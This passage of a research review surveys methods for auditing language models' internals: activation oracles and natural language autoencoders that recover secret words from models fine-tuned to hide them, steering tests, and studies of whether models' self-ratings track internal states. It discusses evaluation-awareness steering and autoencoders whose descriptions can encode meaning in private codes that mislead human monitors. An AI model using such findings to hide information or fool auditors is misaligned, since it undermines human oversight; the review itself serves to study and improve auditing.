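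Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles and found accuracies from 17 to 65 percent. Accuracy depended heavily on the layer. In Qwen3.6-27B, it was 41 percent with activations from three quarters of the way through the subject model and 6 percent with activations from the middle.

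Since oracles are often wrong, an auditor needs to know which answers to trust. Asking the oracle for a confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful information, and for Qwen3.6-27B its average confidence was higher when the answer was wrong. Sampling 20 answers and measuring how often they agreed worked much better. Bauer and colleagues also used agreement, keeping only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6 percent for a single answer to 94.3 percent, but left only 19.4 percent of the cases.

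If the auditor can list the possible words, scoring each one directly works better still. Torrielli and colleagues found that this improved accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it for one, partly because generic words such as "secret" no longer competed with the answer. Bauer and colleagues found a related problem with yes-or-no questions. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no", but the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no" still separated the cases with an area under the curve of 0.83.

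Natural language autoencoders can also find secret words without being given a question. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers, without retraining them, to twelve fine-tuned subject models. The secret word appeared in the verbalisers' descriptions at 14 to 27 percent of token positions.

### Blind spots for particular concepts

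Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles worked worse after training on the suspect model's own activations, though an auditor might expect such training to help. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words, then trained a new oracle on each copy's activations. The table shows how often oracles recovered the hidden word from subjects that would give hints and had been fine-tuned only on the Taboo task.

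| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A subject hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A subject hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training the oracle on any fine-tuned subject made it somewhat worse, but its performance dropped most on the word present throughout its training. Every oracle did worse on subjects trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences were smaller.

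Probes could still recover the hidden word from activations inside the oracle that failed to output it. Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to changes in the oracle's middle and later layers, which turn what it has read into an answer.

A plausible explanation is that the hidden word was present in every training activation, whatever the question and the correct answer, so the oracle could learn to ignore it. This is also a problem for injection tests, because an oracle could pass on twenty other concepts and still miss the one the auditor cares about. The test set has to include that concept, or at least concepts that were constantly present during the oracle's training.

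### Whole-chain tests

Published whole-chain tests are rarer and mostly involve natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues injected into Claude Opus 4.6 a contrastive direction between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. They then took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description mentioned a test.

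At a strength of 0.1, steering towards being tested increased the share of aware transcripts on all six evaluations, and steering the other way reduced it. On two of the six, one of general knowledge and one of science, the model's own text never mentioned being tested. In a separate set of three evaluations, the share fell steadily as the strength went from 0 to −0.1. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critical paper, accepts this experiment as corroboration.

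The result is good evidence of sensitivity but weaker evidence about the subject's processing. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so part of the injection reached the verbaliser directly. They also measured only one concept, so specificity remains uncertain.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to separating the reader from the chain. The researchers injected concepts at layer 12 of the subject and gave the verbaliser activations from different depths. It named the concept more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, even though it had been trained only on layer 24. Reading at layer 12 comes close to testing the reader alone, while reading at layer 24 also depends on twelve more layers of the subject's computation. The gap suggests that the concept weakens or changes form between those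 layers. It could weaken relative to the rest of the activation even if no layer removes it, because activations usually grow with depth.

A version of the reader that took activations from several layers at once was more sensitive. The researchers found this unsurprising because one of its inputs came from close to the injection.

The table sorts the evaluations by what they test.

| Kind of test | Source of the right answer | Studies |
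|---|---|---|
| Reader only | Label of a known vector | Pepper and colleagues, Meng and colleagues |
| Reader only | Arithmetic on activations | Blasi Núñez and colleagues |
| Known answer, no injection | Fine-tuning of the subject model | Karvonen and colleagues, Torrielli and colleagues, Bersia and Gaintseva |
| Whole chain | Concept injected into the subject model | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* |

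The main gap is in the testing of activation oracles. None of the eleven tasks in AObench injects a known concept into the subject model, although an oracle could take the resulting activations as input without any change to its design.

### Editing a description and steering with the difference

Researchers can also test natural language autoencoders in reverse, because the reconstructor turns text into activations. Given a description that the model is planning to write "rabbit", a researcher can replace "rabbit" with "mouse", convert the change into a vector, and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

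Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet. The prompt ended with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break before the second line, the verbaliser's description already mentioned a rabbit repeatedly. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor (AR) and took the difference:

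$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

They then added this direction to the subject's activation at the line break only:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

At doses of 0.5 and above, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

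Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, instead of adding the difference, had no effect in Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The plan in Opus may therefore have most influence at a different layer from the one used.

#### What else could produce the rhyme

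The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the vector might make that word more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at the end of the formula and steered the model there with the averaged difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was a number. The edit did not add a request for odd numbers, so the model had to work out the consequence of the penalty. However, the original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

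The test also depends much more on the reconstructor than on the verbaliser. A person could write one description of a poem about a rabbit and another about a mouse, convert both with the reconstructor, and steer with the difference, without the verbaliser having read the activation. If that worked equally well, the rhyme would not show that the verbaliser had read anything. *VERS* (2026) extends the method to reasoning models, using edited descriptions to shorten their reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test hand-written texts, so this control is still missing.

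Dividing by $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is also a problem because it gives every edit the same strength, even one that hardly changes the reconstruction. The vector for such an edit could consist mostly of incidental effects of the new wording. Reporting the length of $\Delta$ before scaling, alongside the length produced by a paraphrase that preserves the meaning, would help identify these cases.

### Why a successful edit is compatible with false statements

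The description in the rhyme experiment included several false claims. It quoted a header, "Foolish poetry!", and a request for help with a poem, neither of which was in the prompt. The test could succeed anyway because both versions contained these claims. If the reconstructor combines parts of a description roughly by addition, then

$$\Delta \approx (s + m) - (s + r) = m - r$$

where $r$ is the contribution of the rabbit wording, $m$ is the contribution of the mouse wording, and $s$ is the contribution of everything else. The false statements are part of $s$ and cancel. A successful edit therefore supports only the claim that the researcher edited.

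False claims are common in these descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared claims about the input with the text itself and found that general themes were more often correct than names or details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

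Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on details in the description. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and changed each to a false alternative. Only about 2 percent of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because the same method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Still, training is unlikely to correct a detail that doesn't affect the reconstruction.

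The reconstructor can also rely on a false claim. In small artificial settings where Dingeto knew the exact content of every activation, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard training runs. The verbaliser used false wording consistently, and the reconstructor learned what it stood for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in Claude, where paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French lowered reconstruction quality only slightly.

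In 2026, another group of researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one on ordinary guesses and one on guesses that Claude had made deliberately false. After reinforcement learning, the FVE was 0.70 for the ordinary version and 0.68 for the false-guess version, but a judge model rated 7.6 percent of the ordinary version's claims as plausible, compared with 0.7 percent for the false-guess version. The ordinary version's share had fallen from 21 percent at the start of reinforcement learning. The false guesses usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may partly explain why the false-guess version reconstructed activations well.

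Training did remove some errors. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial guess, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. A sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor, but false claims can survive if they vary with the activation, because they can then help it.

The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and its ordinary version was much less accurate than the autoencoder for Opus 4.6. The researchers put the Opus autoencoder's accuracy at 64 percent for claims about themes, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details. So the experiment's exact rates don't carry over to Claude, but it shows that descriptions can be almost entirely false and still allow good reconstruction.

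Denamganaï (2026) proves a more general version of this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If the verbaliser consistently swapped the meanings of its words and the reconstructor undid the swap, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would be misled. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that a description is true when read in the ordinary way.

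Denamganaï also tested what a judge model could do with the descriptions. Scores were scaled so that a baseline with shuffled evidence got 0 percent and a perfect ranking got 100 percent. On Qwen2.5-7B, methods that used the description or the activation scored 58 to 74 percent at identifying which conversation an account described. When the alternatives were accounts of the same conversation with one or two details changed, a judge reading the description scored 12 percent, or about 25 percent on Gemma-3-12B. The judge scored 92 to 100 percent with the transcript, and 19 percent with an activation oracle's answer in place of the description.

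## Whether readouts track states that nobody injected

Auditors want to read states that arise from ordinary text, where no experimenter has chosen the concept or its strength. Because the correct reading for these states is unknown, researchers measure the same state a second way and check whether the two measures rise and fall together. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) made this comparison in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, using readouts they had also tested by injection. The readouts did far better on injected states than on natural ones.

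### Rating a mood during a conversation

The study covered happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each concept, it compared a probe's output with the model's own rating from 0 to 9. The eight models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Each held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. Sixty topics were everyday ones, such as sourdough baking. The other 40, such as another rejected job application, were meant to bring out one pole of a concept.

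After each reply, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to "rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". The original conversation continued without the question, so no rating could influence a later one. They averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, because the most likely digit hardly varied.

The researchers built the probes much as others build persona vectors, from answers under two opposing system prompts, but they divided the difference in means by the variance:

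$$v \propto \frac{\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{Var}^{+} + \text{Var}^{-}\right)}$$

where the division is separate for each number in the activation. Without it, a single number with a huge variance would have dominated the probes in the Gemma models.

### The checks that the readouts passed

Martorell and Bianchi first steered each model towards opposite poles of each concept and had a judge model pick the reply that sounded, for example, happier. The judge's accuracy ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 across the 32 combinations of model and concept, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In 30 of the 32, accuracy rose with steering strength.

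In the next check, the researchers injected nothing. They told the models to reply "in the happiest way possible" or the saddest, deleted the instruction, and ran the probe on the reply. They did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity. The reply expressing more of the state scored higher in all 32 cases, significantly so in 31. The probes therefore work inside conversations, at least for strongly expressed states. However, a probe that detected only cheerful wording would also pass, because the replies differed in wording.

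Finally, steering the model along the probe's direction while it read the conversation and answered the question moved the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 cases and the wrong way in two. Going from the negative to the positive dose raised the happiness rating by 2.1 points on average and the other ratings by about 1 point.

Random vectors of the same length complicate this result. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the probe direction moved the rating more than all 20 random vectors did for three of the four concepts. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it did so only for happiness, and one random vector moved the interest rating by 3.83 points, compared with 0.70 for the probe direction. But random vectors should move a rating the wrong way about half the time, so 25 successes against two reversals are still good evidence that the ratings depend on the probe directions.

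### How well the ratings followed natural changes

The researchers then compared the ratings with the probe scores when nobody was steering the models. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating changed for each standard deviation of the probe score, averaged over the eight models. The comparison is within conversations and excludes the general trend over turns.

| Where they read the probe | Happiness | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
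|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the reply before the question | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| At the start of the answer to the question | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| At the start of the next ordinary reply | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The state before the question had a significant positive association with the rating in 13 of the 32 cases, and in those it explained about 2 percent of the rating's variance. The state after the question had such an association in 19 cases, and in those it explained 13.6 percent. Across all 32 cases, the state before the question explained 1.0 percent on average and the state after it explained 8.4 percent. These averages avoid the bias of selecting only significant cases.

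The wording of the question may have weakened the associations, because it asked about "right now" while the researchers were comparing the answer with an earlier reply. So they also asked how the model had felt while writing that reply. The associations rose by at most 0.05, and none exceeded 0.11. Larger models did no better at reporting the earlier state.

The ratings and probes also followed different trends over the ten turns.

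| Concept | Change in rating (points) | Change in probe score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +0.70 | −0.63 |
| Interest | +0.86 | −0.51 |
| Focus | +0.46 | −0.33 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 | +0.64 |

Someone who monitored only the ratings would have concluded that the models were becoming happier, more interested and more focused, but the probe readings for all three moved in the opposite direction.

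### Asking the question changes the state

A rating can follow the state after the question without following the state before it because the question itself changes the state. Martorell and Bianchi measured this by comparing the first token of the model's answer to the question with the first token of its next ordinary reply:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{question}} - \bar{s}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\text{SD}(s_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

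Here $s$ is the probe score, and the bars are averages over the same turns of the same conversations. The median absolute shift was 3.1 standard deviations. On average, the scores moved towards sad, bored, distracted and impulsive.

The shift has little to do with moods, because asking the model to rate the length of its last response moved the probe readings by about as much and, on average, in the same directions. All the questions told the model to output only a number, and a model about to write a single digit may be in a different state from one about to give baking advice.

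The mood question also removed much of the variation that an auditor would want to measure. In the median case, probe scores after the question were a fifth as spread out as scores before an ordinary reply. Scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had average correlations of 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the concept. When the score after the mood question replaced the score from the earlier reply, the correlations fell to between 0.00 and 0.17.

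Probe scores measured after the question still reflected some of the earlier conversation. Their correlation with the ratings rose from 0.14 in the first turn to 0.30 in the last four turns. If the scores had reflected nothing before the question, the length of the conversation should have made no difference.

Martorell and Bianchi cite psychological research showing that, similarly, asking people to report an emotion can change their physical response to it. The effect may be smaller for some kinds of report. They describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which adding a request for a confidence rating to a multiple-choice question hardly changed chat models' answer probabilities. In another study they describe, Kumaran and colleagues found that a model forms a representation of its confidence while answering and holds it until someone asks. Confidence may therefore be easier than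 mood to read through a model's reports.

### Why steering moved the ratings anyway

In the main steering test, the injection continued through the question and the answer, so it could directly affect the state after the question. To find out where in the input the injection mattered, Martorell and Bianchi steered the 3-billion-parameter Llama during only part of the input. The table shows the change in rating, in points, from the negative to the positive dose.

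| Concept | Steering throughout | Only before the question | From the question onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering before the question moved the probe score on the previous reply by 9 to 16 times its natural standard deviation but hardly changed three of the four ratings. Natural variation is much smaller, so it was unlikely to affect those ratings.

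A simple model shows how the two results fit together. Let $p$ be the state before the question, $q$ the state after it and $r$ the rating:

$$q = a + kp, \qquad r = bq$$

Suppose $b = 0.5$ and $k = 0.05$, so that very little of the earlier state survives the question. An injection of 4 that lasts throughout adds 4 to $p$ and another 4 directly to $q$, which raises the rating by $0.5 \times (4 + 0.05 \times 4) = 2.1$ points. A natural difference of 1 in $p$ changes the rating by only $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$ points. The injection test shows that the rating depends causally on the direction, but the rating is almost useless for finding out what state the model was in before the question.

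Turning off the injection before asking the question makes the test much more informative about earlier states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this, and their Qwen model still reported injections, so turning the injection off doesn't prevent every model from reporting it. But only one model was tested this way using mood ratings.

Martorell and Bianchi concluded in an earlier version of their study that small models could track their own emotive states. In 40 conversations with the same 3-billion-parameter Llama, the ratings had correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the probe scores on the reply before the question. Random directions did much worse, and steering moved the ratings. In the later version, the associations for that model and position were only between 0.01 and 0.06.

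The researchers changed the probes, the conversations and the statistical analysis between versions, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. The switch to comparisons within conversations is probably not the whole explanation, because the average correlation was still only about 0.1 when the later version compared different conversations at the same turn. The steering result held up through all these changes, so it could not be used to predict whether the correlation would.

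### Whether a rating follows its own concept

Even after the question, the ratings were not specific to their matching probes. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with all four probes. The matching probe had the strongest association in 9 of 32 cases and the weakest in 10. Picking probes at random would find the strongest in 8 cases on average. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the happiness probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

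Similarity between the probe directions explained little of this. The ratings for interest and focus correlated at 0.44 on average, while the corresponding probe scores correlated at −0.02 before the question and 0.24 after it. The ratings seem to share something that the probe scores don't, perhaps a general tendency to give higher or lower numbers.

It was also unclear whether the ratings were about the model. The researchers also asked how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed, and asked the same about the assistant in the third person. The model's rating of itself was associated with both. For focus, it was closer to the rating of the user than to that of the assistant. Much of a self-rating may therefore be an impression of the whole conversation that anyone could form by reading it.

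### Predicting labels from the model's own activations

Another way to test reports of natural states is to turn those states into labels. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, gave models sentences about moral and immoral acts. They averaged the activations for each sentence, projected the average onto a chosen direction, and labelled the sentence 0 or 1 according to the score. The model then received a series of labelled sentences, with no explanation of the labels, and had to predict the label of a new one.

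One direction came from a probe for morality. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Llama-3.1-8B improved as it received more examples. It did best with the morality direction, and it did better with higher-ranked components than with lower-ranked ones. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a limited part of their own activations.

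A model can predict the labels in their test without using its activations in any special way, because an activation depends on the sentence that produced it. If label 1 mostly goes to kind acts, the model can learn that rule from the examples. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues tested this with classifiers that received only the average of the sentence's word vectors, before any layer of the model had processed them. Given the same number of examples, these classifiers predicted the principal-component labels at least as well as the model did.

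For the morality direction, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The resulting direction was still well defined but no longer corresponded to morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

The shuffled test is weaker evidence than the test with word vectors. Li and colleagues had found that models do worse on directions with little variance, and an arbitrary direction may have little, so the model could have failed for that reason. The word-vector result shows that success on this task is no evidence that the model has access to its activations, though it doesn't show that the model ignores them.

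#### The same problem with conflicting beliefs

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used labels that seem harder to guess from the text. Their prompts contradicted something the model knew, such as by giving Rome as the capital of France. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, divided the scores into three groups, and had the model predict the group from 30 examples.

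Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the word vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and answer scored | Model's own prediction | Classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, true answer | 46 | 50 |
| Llama-3-70B, false answer | 54 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, true answer | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-27B, false answer | 42 | 50 |

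The classifiers had no information about whether there was a conflict. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers relied on something like how common each name is, which affects how well models recall facts about it.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also ran a test in which they injected an activation that represented the false answer and kept the text the same. The model's predictions shifted accordingly. This shows that the representation affects the report, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut through the text, even though the text stayed the same. If the model computes its prediction from its representations of the two names, changing one of those representations will change the prediction too.

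*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed the clues from the text in a related test of whether models can control their activations. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence and raise a score whose meaning nobody explained. It moved the measure in the rewarded direction in 45 of 120 settings, and the effects were small.

### Other comparisons without steering

The comparison with an outsider also works for states other than activations. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discussed a model that correctly inferred its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Song, Lederman and colleagues examined such reports more closely in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. According to Aoki and colleagues, models generally reported a high temperature when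 asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. Another model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as well.

Plunkett and colleagues report a more encouraging result, in work that Singh and colleagues describe as the most carefully controlled positive case. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy. For each person, the researchers drew random weights for five features and left them out of the training text. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights their choices implied. Models without this training gave answers unrelated to the weights, so common sense about such choices can't explain the result.

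The second measure here is behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on a probe being accurate. But the weights are stable preferences rather than passing states, and the models may be recalling a fact about themselves that they learned in training. Reporting such weights accurately is therefore weak evidence that a model can report its state in the middle of a conversation.

Models' reports about their personalities have matched their behaviour less well. Martorell and Bianchi cite Han and colleagues, who found that models describe their personalities consistently but don't act as they describe. Martorell and Bianchi also discuss a study by Kaiser and Enderby of models that deny being sentient, in which classifiers trained on the models' activations gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. The classifier results are consistent with the denials, but nobody has an independent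 way to check either.

### Designing a test on natural states

The second measure has to be good enough for a weak association to mean something. If the probe is noisy, even a perfect report will seem to follow it poorly. The standard correction in psychology is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. Martorell and Bianchi's probe scores at the first token of a reply had typical correlations of 0.32 to 0.45 with the scores over the rest of that reply. If the probe's reliability were 0.4 and the rating had no noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.32. The associations they found before the question were 0.11 or less, so noise in the probe alone probably doesn't account for them. It remains possible that the probe measures something other than the state the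 rating describes, and a third measure, such as the model's later choices, would help settle this.

Researchers should take the second measure before they ask for the report. This is easy with a language model, because they can copy the conversation and question only the copy. Psychologists can't copy people, so they have no equally clean way to separate a state from the effect of asking about it.

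Researchers also need to compare each report with measures of other concepts and with what a reader could infer from the text. If a happiness rating tracks an interest probe as well as it tracks a happiness probe, it measures general mood at best. If a simple classifier can predict the state being rated from the words alone, the report may add nothing that researchers couldn't learn by reading the transcript.

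The conversations also have to vary enough. At the first turn, the correlation between ratings and the probe score at the start of the reply was 0.27 for topics meant to bring out one pole and 0.13 for everyday topics. A readout might detect a large change even if it misses the small differences between two chats about houseplants. But the wording of the emotional topics may also have influenced the ratings directly, so a higher correlation on them does not necessarily mean a better readout.

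Injection tests can reproduce some of these conditions. An experimenter could measure the standard deviation of a probe score across ordinary conversations, inject the concept strongly enough to shift the score by one or two standard deviations, and stop injecting before the question. If the model's rating still changed, it would be much more likely to track natural states than a rating that changes only under a strong injection that continues into the answer.
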